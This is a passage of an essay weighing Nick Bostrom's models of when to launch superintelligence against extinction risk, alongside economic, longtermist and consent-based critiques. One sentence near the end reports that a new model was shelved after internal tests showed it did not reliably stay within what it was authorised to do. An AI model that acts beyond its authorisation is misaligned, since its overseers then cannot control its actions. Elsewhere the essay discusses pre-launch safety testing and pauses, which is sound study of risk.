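The results are far less stable when safety progress is slower. With progress of 1% a year, a person facing a 50% risk should launch at once if all years count equally, but wait 29 years if she discounts future years by 3%. With progress of 0.1% and an initial risk of 80%, the best wait with discounting is 612 years, which for people alive today amounts to never.

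A higher discount rate can either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If life after the launch is no better than life now, a higher rate always favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the distant years at stake. If life will be much better, an impatient person also dislikes putting it off. With life twice as good, 10% safety progress and an initial risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But with 1% progress and an initial risk of 80%, the same increase lengthens it from 22 years to 31.

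### Pausing once the system exists

So far the model assumes that superintelligence could be launched at any time and that safety improves at a steady pace. But nobody can launch superintelligence yet, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems without knowing what the final one will look like. Bostrom therefore divides the future into the years before AGI is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause afterwards.

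He expects safety work to speed up when the pause begins, because researchers would have the real system. They could run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails and use its own abilities to make it safer. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems. The last column below shows what his rates imply if AGI were ready today with a 50% probability of catastrophe, using the slower of the two rates for the third stage of the pause.

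| Stage | Length | Safety progress a year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 50% |
| Pause: burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Pause: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Pause: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% |
| Pause: very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

In this example the best pause is 1.3 years, with a launch at 26% risk. The best pause would also be 1.3 years if the risk had started at 20%, but 6.3 years if it had started at 80%. When AGI is ten or twenty years away, safety work has already removed much of the risk by the time AGI arrives, and the best pause is never longer than 1.3 years.

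These answers depend heavily on the assumed schedule. Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's table, 32 end exactly when one of the stages does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. He gives sensible reasons for expecting progress to come in a burst and then slow down, but the lengths and rates are only illustrative. If the burst lasted twice as long, many of the best pauses would be longer.

He also asks what would happen if someone could choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose it would normally take 20 years, the risk today is 50%, and safety work removes 5% of it a year until then. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, at a risk of 26%. Waiting the 20 years and then pausing for the best length of time would lower the risk to about 10%, but ordinary deaths would continue for almost two more decades. If AGI is only five years away and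 the initial risk is 80% or more, hurrying has no benefit in the model.

These results lead to the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand. A late pause is valuable as long as having the real system makes safety work much more productive. Hurrying is valuable only if that is true and hurrying does not itself make the system more dangerous. In the model, the only downside of hurrying is losing the safety work that would have been done in the years it skips.

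The best length of the pause also depends on how dangerous life is in the meantime. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, because they could spread biological weapons or help start a war, while new medicines need years of trials. If the death rate during the pause doubles, the best pause is shorter, though usually not by much.

A treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would have the opposite effect. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now. In the example with a 50% risk and AGI ready today, lowering the death rate during the pause to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it becomes 14.9 years. When a reader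 suggested preserving people's bodies or brains for later revival, Bostrom agreed that progress on this or on longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile. He added that if people could become individually and collectively safe, concern for those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

### Testing before the launch

These calculations all assume that the people in charge know the probability of catastrophe. In Bostrom's last model, they have to learn about it from tests. When AGI is ready, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r.

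The seven possible risks average 50%, and safety work has lowered that average to 40% by the first test. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a fail raises it to about 64%. A single pass is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone will pass more often than not. A run of passes or failures is much stronger evidence.

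With tests, the people in charge can follow a rule for deciding when to launch instead of fixing the date in advance. If AGI were ready today and progress in the third stage of the pause were at the slower rate, the average pause under the best rule would be 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Without tests, they could not tell the two systems apart and would have to wait equally long for both.

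Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the average risk at launch. In one scenario it brings the launch forward by about two years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% by his measure, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He notes that tests help only if the people in charge will let a bad result delay the launch.

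### What Bostrom does not conclude

The person-affecting view leaves out the loss of future generations, and Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. When readers objected to the person-affecting view, Bostrom answered that he would not argue that it was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He says the later work on the impersonal view "might never get done".

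The models also rest on the assumption that someone can set the launch date. In practice, no one fully controls the timing, and there may be no single launch, since companies could gradually deploy stronger systems. This is partly why Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on his results. A pause that is ideal in the models might be impossible to achieve, or trying to achieve it might do harm.

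Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving no time to learn from weaker systems. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom finds such dangers "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely they are, and he leaves them out of his calculations.

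He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which might cover the 3.6-month burst of safety progress but probably not the 1.3-year pause that is best in many of his scenarios. The longer pause would require rival companies or governments to cooperate. He thinks a competitor might agree to stop if the case for more precautions were very clear, and that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time. Wider government bans and treaties carry more of the dangers on his list.

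## How does the acceptable risk change with what one values?

Bostrom's thresholds are high because he counts the years that people alive today can expect to live. Someone who cares about other things can agree with all his estimates and still reject most of the risks he would accept.

### Wealth and years of life

Economists who study the same choice usually begin with growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but might kill them all. He starts from the roughly $250,000 at which Americans seem to value a year of life, six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10%, so it is worth running. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should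 switch the AI off at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

As people get richer, more wealth matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running an AI that makes them richer but could cause extinction. That point depends on their risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if the coefficient is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a society with a coefficient of 1 would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. A society with a coefficient of 2 would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

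Jones's second model is closer to surgery. Launching the AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2% a year to 10%. The highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − U0/U1, where U0 is the value of the future without AI and U1 is its value after a successful launch. This formula is the same as the patient's, with value in place of years. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and one that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight.

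| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, a person would refuse infinite wealth at a 10% risk of death because the value of a year has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Risking the 6 to get the 7 would make sense up to a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would take people part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the threshold to 7.1%. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's work also notes that, in his first model, growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

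Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. With a coefficient of 2, halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 26%, and fivefold growth adds only three percentage points. If the death rate fell to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, the acceptable risk would be about 50% with a coefficient of 2 and 48% with a coefficient of 3. So the surgery argument can still hold for someone strongly averse to gambling for money, as long as AI would make people live much longer. A person who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives should accept a risk of only a few per cent.

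Jones notes that people will also disagree about how much risk to accept because some are richer than others. A poor person gains more from each extra dollar, so it makes sense for them to accept more risk for a higher standard of living.

### Why one estimate is thousands of times stricter

*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The calculation counts gains in consumption but not longer lives. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, she would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With 1.5 she would accept 0.28% (the paper's text says 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%), and with 2 only about 0.001%. With 0.7, the value of wealth grows faster than she discounts it, so she would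 accept any risk short of certainty.

The direction matches Jones's result, but 0.001% is thousands of times lower than his 4.9% because of an assumption about how good life already is. Both models give death a value of zero and need some level of consumption at which life is no better than death. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures imply that an average American consumes seven times that level. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which leaves almost no room for life to improve. Using Jones's seven in the same calculation raises the tolerable risk from 0.001% to about 8%. Very small thresholds like this are therefore weak evidence about how much risk people should take. The threshold still drops sharply once the coefficient goes above 1, and *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that most empirical estimates are above 1.

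With a coefficient of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, provided that extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. This is because she discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year of life that far away counts for about 0.3% of a year now. Many people would say that she has ignored everyone who would have lived later.

### When humanity's survival comes first

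Jones points out that his planner sees no difference between a tenth of the population dying and a one in ten chance that everybody dies, since each person faces the same danger either way. But the survivors of the first disaster could have children, while the second would leave no survivors. Jones accepts that many people would want to treat the two differently, and that this could lower his thresholds.

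On an impersonal view the difference is enormous. Bostrom took that view himself in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that a civilisation spread across the stars could support so many lives that every second of delay in getting there wastes a huge number of them. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a little of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since that is 1% of a future that could last more than a billion years. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

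Waiting is not free on this view either, since something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In 2021 Damon Binder built a small model in which the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a safe, flourishing future. Humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction, m, until it launches superintelligence. A successful launch ends all such dangers and a failed one kills everyone. If safety work reduces the catastrophe probability at a continuous rate k, waiting stops being worthwhile when that probability falls to

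p = m / (m + k).

This is almost the same as the launch threshold in Bostrom's timing model. The main difference is that m is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, rather than the chance that one person dies. Humanity's chance is far smaller, so the threshold is much lower. The table below assumes safety progress of 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
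|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average living person | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A government afraid of being destroyed | 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Humanity, facing natural disasters only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 94 years | 103 years |

Binder put the other dangers to humanity at 0.1% a year, and other estimates are not far off. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with roughly 10 percentage points of it from AI. That leaves less than 7 points for other dangers over most of a century, or a little under 0.1% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the other dangers came to 0.5% a year, for instance, the threshold would be 4.5%, still much less than the 18.6% Bostrom's average person would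 accept.

McAleese (2022) reaches a similar rule without the formula in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay therefore reduces the total risk as long as all other dangers together add less than one point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters add about 0.0001% a year. Future technologies such as engineered pathogens could add far more, so he doesn't recommend waiting as long as possible.

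The long waits in the table depend on safety work making steady progress for decades, which nobody can promise. If progress stopped, k would be zero and the threshold would rise to 100%. Humanity would be certain to die out eventually without superintelligence, so even a very risky launch would be better than never launching. Counting future people is therefore a strong reason to wait as long as waiting makes the launch safer, but it doesn't justify giving up superintelligence forever.

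Jones found another way concern for the future can favour a gamble. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. The population would eventually double too, and a planner who counts every future life equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. But this planner must launch now or never. If she could wait 50 years for a safer launch, future generations would still get nearly all of the benefit.

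The gap between the rows of the table also creates a danger, because a government that fears for its own survival would launch at a risk far too high for humanity. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore make everyone less safe. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a government with a threshold of 8.7% would launch instead of continuing to wait.

### Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy

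Most people's values fall between the first and third rows of the table. They want to live, and they would also give up something so that humanity carries on after them. The timing model can show what a moderate sacrifice would achieve.

Take an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. With Bostrom's figures, a person who waits t years can expect to live

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t) years.

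Her life expectancy is highest, at 1,121 years, if the launch comes after 8 months, when the risk is 18.6%. Suppose she would accept a tenth less, or 1,009 years. Solving E(t) = 1,009 for the later date gives t = 10.9 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.2 × 0.9^10.9, or about 6.4%.

| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 10.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she lives to see the launch | 98% | 76% |
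| Risk of extinction at launch | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Chance that she gets the long life | 80% | 71% |
| Her life expectancy | 1,121 years | 1,009 years |

She gives up 9 percentage points of her own chance of a very long life to cut the chance of human extinction by 12 points. The trade is worth it if she values humanity's survival, apart from her own, at more than about 900 years of her own life. In this model, that is only two-thirds of the 1,400-year life she hopes for.

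She might not have to give up anything, because the model's death rate is too high for the next few years. If the rate stayed at today's 0.8%, her expected life would be longest with a date 10.8 years away, almost the same date she reached by giving up a tenth. The real rate would rise, so an 11-year wait would probably mean giving up between nothing and a tenth.

The best launch date for one person is therefore a poor guide to what even a fairly selfish person should want. Her life expectancy changes slowly around its peak. Launching today would give her 1,120 years, only one year less than launching on the best date. Moving the launch past that date would likewise take little from her at first, and humanity's chances would keep improving with the delay.

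### Do people now alive care whether humanity survives?

When Bostrom posted his paper online, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Bostrom set out to judge what is good for existing people but counted only how long and how well they live. Existing people also care about what happens after they die. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happy lives. In Bostrom's calculation, that outcome is bad only if it makes living people's lives shorter or worse.

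Bostrom replied that governments act much more as if they were serving their present citizens than all possible future people. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for people now alive, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka granted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but he thought Bostrom's calculation assumed that they don't care at all. The previous calculation suggests that this difference matters a great deal, since even limited concern for humanity's survival can delay the launch by a decade.

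Jan Kulveit, another commenter, gave examples of what the calculation leaves out, such as wanting one's children to have happy lives and not wanting the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. That may be true of concern for particular relatives, but it doesn't apply to the wish that humanity should continue, which only favours safety.

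Habryka also asked how the argument would have applied to earlier generations. Suppose someone in 1800 had offered the whole world the same gamble between a 1,400-year life and immediate extinction. For people who expected to live another 30 years, the now-or-never formula makes any extinction risk below 1 − 30/1,400, or about 98%, acceptable. The billions of people born since would not have counted in the decision.

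Nobody could have made such an offer in 1800, and a defender of the argument can add that people should have waited if the odds were improving. But under the timing model, they should have waited years, not centuries, at 10% safety progress, and accepted at once with no progress. Anyone who thinks they ought to have refused a 90% risk of extinction must give some weight to people who did not exist yet. It is hard to see why those people should have counted in 1800 if the people of 2200 don't count now. A strict believer in the person-affecting view can still say that the people of 1800 would have wronged nobody by accepting, since those who were never born cannot complain. In that case the example shows only how much one must accept to hold the view.

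Bostrom's defence, that he was examining only one part of a mixed moral view, is fair for the calculations. Philosophers often work this way, and he had done the same for the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" and other papers. Habryka answered that the paper doesn't always keep to that limit. Its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people are left out. Habryka seems right about this. The choice between the surgery and Russian roulette analogies depends partly on whether a patient's death is an adequate stand-in for the end of humanity, and adopting the person-affecting view settles that before the calculation starts.

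### How bad people think extinction would be

Another commenter sided with Bostrom and cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference was greater between the first and second futures or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third regarded extinction as uniquely bad, since going from 80% to 100% adds fewer deaths but ends the human future.

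Most participants thought that extinction should be prevented, but they did not regard it as uniquely bad. This supports Bostrom's claim that people think mainly about those who are alive. The answers changed, however, when the researchers changed the question. More people regarded extinction as uniquely bad in each of these cases:

- The species at risk was an animal and not humanity.
- The catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them.
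- The researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences.
- Survivors of the smaller catastrophe would go on to build a far better world.

The researchers concluded that people who picture billions of deaths tend to think about the deaths and forget the future. When nobody dies, as in the infertility case, more people notice what humanity would lose. The infertility case is close to Habryka's example, and the result gives him some support.

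The case of the better world had the strongest effect, and most participants then did regard extinction as uniquely bad. It also most resembles the argument for superintelligence, which is that it would end disease and ageing. A person who believes this has more to gain from a successful launch, but by the participants' reasoning humanity also has more to lose from a failed one. Participants were not asked how many years of their own lives they would give up to protect that future, so we don't know whether they would accept the 11-year wait.

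## Is humanity in the position of the surgical patient?

Bostrom's thresholds depend on how well the surgery analogy fits humanity's situation. A heart patient can sensibly accept a dangerous operation because she is dying, surgeons know that the operation works, no safer treatment exists and she can't wait for one. She also signs a consent form. Bostrom's critics doubt that humanity is in this position, and he has replied to several of them.

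### Who is ill?

Ageing will kill everyone alive today, but humanity could still last for millions of years because births replace the people who die. The heart patient risks a life that she was about to lose anyway, whereas a failed launch of advanced AI would also end humanity, which wasn't dying. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that an ordinary operation endangers only the person who has it, and asked what parent would take this risk with their children's lives.

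Bostrom can reply that his analogy is about individual people, each of whom is ill. He also argues that they are not safe without superintelligence, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order could devastate those now alive even if humanity later recovered. As a species, though, humanity looks fairly healthy. Few healthy people in their early twenties would agree to heart surgery, and their death rate is only a little lower than the 0.1% a year that Binder gives for the risk of human extinction from everything except AI.

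The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table compared two launches, much as Jones compared a partial disaster with a gamble with everyone's lives. One launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone, while the other is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen by lottery, and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The launches are equally good under the now-or-never formula. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his catastrophe probability can stand for the share of the population expected to die. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the lottery morally reprehensible. But anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer it to the other launch.

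Bostrom answered that the formula only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable. He added that killing the losers of a lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that a lottery leaves some people with far more life than others. The distinction between killing and allowing is a reasonable defence for a government that fails to stop a launch, but a much weaker one for the company that carries it out.

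Some people also don't regard ageing as an illness. One commenter observed that societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity, and asked how the calculation would change if the extra years counted for nothing. Only the quality of life would then matter, and the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − q0/q1, which is 50% if life becomes twice as good and 9% if it becomes 10% better.

Bostrom discusses a milder version, the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about seventy add little to a life. He accepts that it would justify a much longer delay, since a launch would risk decades that young people value in order to gain centuries that would add little to their lives. But he suspects that the view appeals to people because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and decline, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues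 of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who answered on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. The study is good evidence that sick old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

### Would superintelligence be a cure?

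Many patients have recovered after heart surgery, but nobody has ever recovered from old age. The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that hopes of superintelligent AI solving such problems rest on a muddled idea of intelligence. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are intelligent in different ways that suit their circumstances, so there may be no single scale on which a superintelligence would sit above humans. An AI with every mental ability in the highest degree could perhaps solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited AI would be easier to build but might lack an ability needed for a particular problem.

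The chapter also argues that problems such as climate change persist largely because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests, and that advice from a more intelligent AI may not change this. The argument is persuasive for climate change, the chapter's main example, but less so for medicine, because a drug that reversed ageing would work for anyone who took it, whether or not governments cooperated. The chapter's case for doubting AI's abilities is also dated, since it relies on research published up to 2024 and the systems have improved a great deal since.

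Bostrom's argument doesn't need the cure to be certain. Suppose a launch that kills nobody has only some chance of ending ageing, and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. The formulas for launching now or never, and for launching once more waiting isn't worthwhile, then give these results:

| Chance that a safe launch ends ageing | Life expectancy after a safe launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Launch threshold, 10% safety progress |
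|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 720 years | 94% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% | 4.9% |

The chapter concludes that AI is much more likely to fail to solve our biggest problems than to solve them. A one in ten chance of a cure is consistent with that, and it barely changes the best time to launch for someone who values all years equally. Even a small chance of 1,400 years of life is worth a lot to them. The lower chance matters far more to an impatient person. With a 3% discount rate, cutting the chance of a cure from 100% to 10% reduces the highest risk worth accepting in a now-or-never choice from 44% to about 7%.

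A cure could also take years to arrive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström describes the hope of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If a cure for ageing came at the end of that decade, a person with a life expectancy of two years today would have less than a 1% chance of living to receive it, assuming a constant death rate, as Bostrom does. Each year of delay would still add about a year's worth of deaths, but the people saved by hurrying would mostly be in fair health today. Most of those now dying, who most resemble the heart patient, would die anyway.

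Another commenter asked why everyone should expect to receive the cure. If it went only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000 for the average person but still 97% for the billionaires. So the surgery argument also depends on people trusting whoever controls the superintelligence to share what it discovers.

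In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller, an economist at Smith College, describes what AI can do for a patient so far. He had a stroke at 57 and has been in constant pain since. He gives an AI his medical history, and it suggests diets, exercises and treatments and estimates their risks. It helps him to spend 90 minutes a day looking at green light or wearing glasses that let through only green. But he still has the knot of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain that caused the stroke.

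### Other treatments

A patient who could take a drug instead has much less reason to risk surgery. Yudkowsky proposes several alternatives to superintelligence in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares. Researchers could continue work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines and use narrow AI, built for particular tasks, to speed it up. Doctors could also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's sick and dying would very likely have a better chance of survival this way. Anyone who shares their belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can easily agree, but someone who puts the risk at 20% would need much more confidence in the alternatives.

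Brain preservation is a way to survive the wait for a cure, so it weakens the case for hurrying. Suppose it has an even chance of working and a successful superintelligence would revive everyone for whom it worked. A person who had arranged to be preserved would then lose only half as much by dying before the launch. With safety progress of 10% a year in Bostrom's model, an immediate launch would be best for her only if the risk were below 10%, compared with 18.6% without preservation. At an initial risk of 50%, the best time to launch would be after about 17 years instead of 9.4.

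Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades. Yet hardly anyone signs up, which he blames on social obstacles, including the prospect of a long break from the life one knows. He thinks people would take longevity medicine more readily, but it has advanced slowly so far. AI short of full general intelligence might speed it up, which he gives as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

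One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Another defended him by citing his calculations for a falling death rate. The complaint still seems fair, because those calculations assume that a medical breakthrough happens. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify waiting 50 years, so its probability matters about as much as the speed of safety research.

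Another commenter, who had read only the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, called its central framing "a terribly false dichotomy". He took Bostrom to be offering a choice between a superintelligence that could solve almost anything and a future in which people became no wiser or more capable. He thought AI without the autonomy and generality of superintelligence could also bring very large benefits, including better human judgement, which would make people less likely to take foolish gambles. He allowed that overcoming some obstacles might require a superintelligence, and he worried in particular that AI would spread the means of destruction. Bostrom does consider intermediate systems in the body of the paper, but he expects them to make the world more dangerous before they make it healthier. How long people should wait depends heavily on which effect comes first, and that is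 an empirical question.

### Can the operation wait?

Miller has himself had to decide whether to wait for a better treatment. His risk of another stroke is a few per cent a year. Surgery would be extremely risky. Radiation might lower the stroke risk over several years, but it would not help immediately and might fail. His doctors disagree, and his beliefs about AI have pushed him towards doing nothing. He would have gone through a risky treatment for nothing if AI kills everyone, and a much safer operation may be available within a few years if AI transforms medicine. So a real patient with a dangerous condition leans towards waiting, because he expects the odds to improve and can bear the risk in the meantime.

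Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about humanity. They think it would be a great tragedy if nobody ever built smarter-than-human minds, but they want to take the time to do it properly, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. This is a good objection to the 97% threshold, which comes from comparing an immediate launch with none at all. It is weaker against the rest of Bostrom's paper, which is mostly about how long to wait. Bostrom and the pair still disagree about how fast the risk would fall and whether a pause would ever end. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

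In Bostrom's model, the waiting eventually ends because the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. One reader suspected otherwise, arguing that if people calculate that they should wait three years, they will get the same answer next year and every year after that. But at a risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years.

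However, people may not stick to the calculation. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, and thinks they might postpone the launch each time the date arrives. He expects competition to prevent endless delay if there are several developers, and worries more about a single developer or international body with no rival.

In 2026 the companies provided some evidence on whether they can wait. Amodei had ended an essay with "We have no time to lose", which Häggström found appalling. But in September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for an extra year or two. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported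 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that the race makes every delay impossible. They also meet one of Bostrom's conditions for useful safety tests, that developers let a bad result delay a launch. But a single company made them, and two weeks is short even compared with the 3.6-month burst of safety work in Bostrom's schedule. A wait of several years would require rival developers to stop as well, and agreeing with Amodei in public commits them to very little.

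### Who signs the consent form?

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to have surgery, but nobody can individually opt out of a launch of superintelligence. In his 2025 paper, Häggström considers whether medicine's rule of informed consent could apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. If a majority could decide, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent, because they could not opt out.

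Häggström therefore replaces the medical rule with a call for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. His 2026 essay calls for agreement from at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He calls Bostrom's silence on the matter shockingly elitist.

Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the comments that the analysis lets a social planner time the operation and gives the patient's own preferences no role. Bostrom answered that a patient has the final say over surgery, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. He meant his analysis to inform a decision about AI in the same way, whoever ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply answers the charge that doing the calculation is itself undemocratic, but not Häggström's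 demand, which concerns what has to happen before anyone acts on the result.

A vote could easily differ from the choice of Bostrom's average person. Of the 67 parents who said what risk of death they would accept to cure a child's sickle cell disease, 25 would accept a 15% risk. In a hospital, those 25 could choose the transplant and the other 42 could refuse it. If a single vote had decided for every child, a transplant with a 15% risk would have been rejected for all of them. One with a 5% risk would have won by only 36 to 31, and the 31 families who had refused it would have had to go through with it.

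Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this, and people's answers would probably depend on whether they believed they would get the 1,000 years. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

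A majority that refuses superintelligence also decides for everyone else, because a ban would deny it to people with no other hope. A patient who refuses surgery, by contrast, doesn't stop other patients from having it. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, and the old and sick are also less able to wait. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average. This is a good reason to count their interests heavily, but it doesn't show that they would accept the gamble, since a poor parent has as much reason as a rich one to fear for her children.

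Voters would also need to know how many operations they were agreeing to. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the risk of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson means the total risk from continued AI development. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The risks would not be independent, because surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe. But each new model is more capable than those before it, so that evidence may not carry over.

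### Survival without a cure

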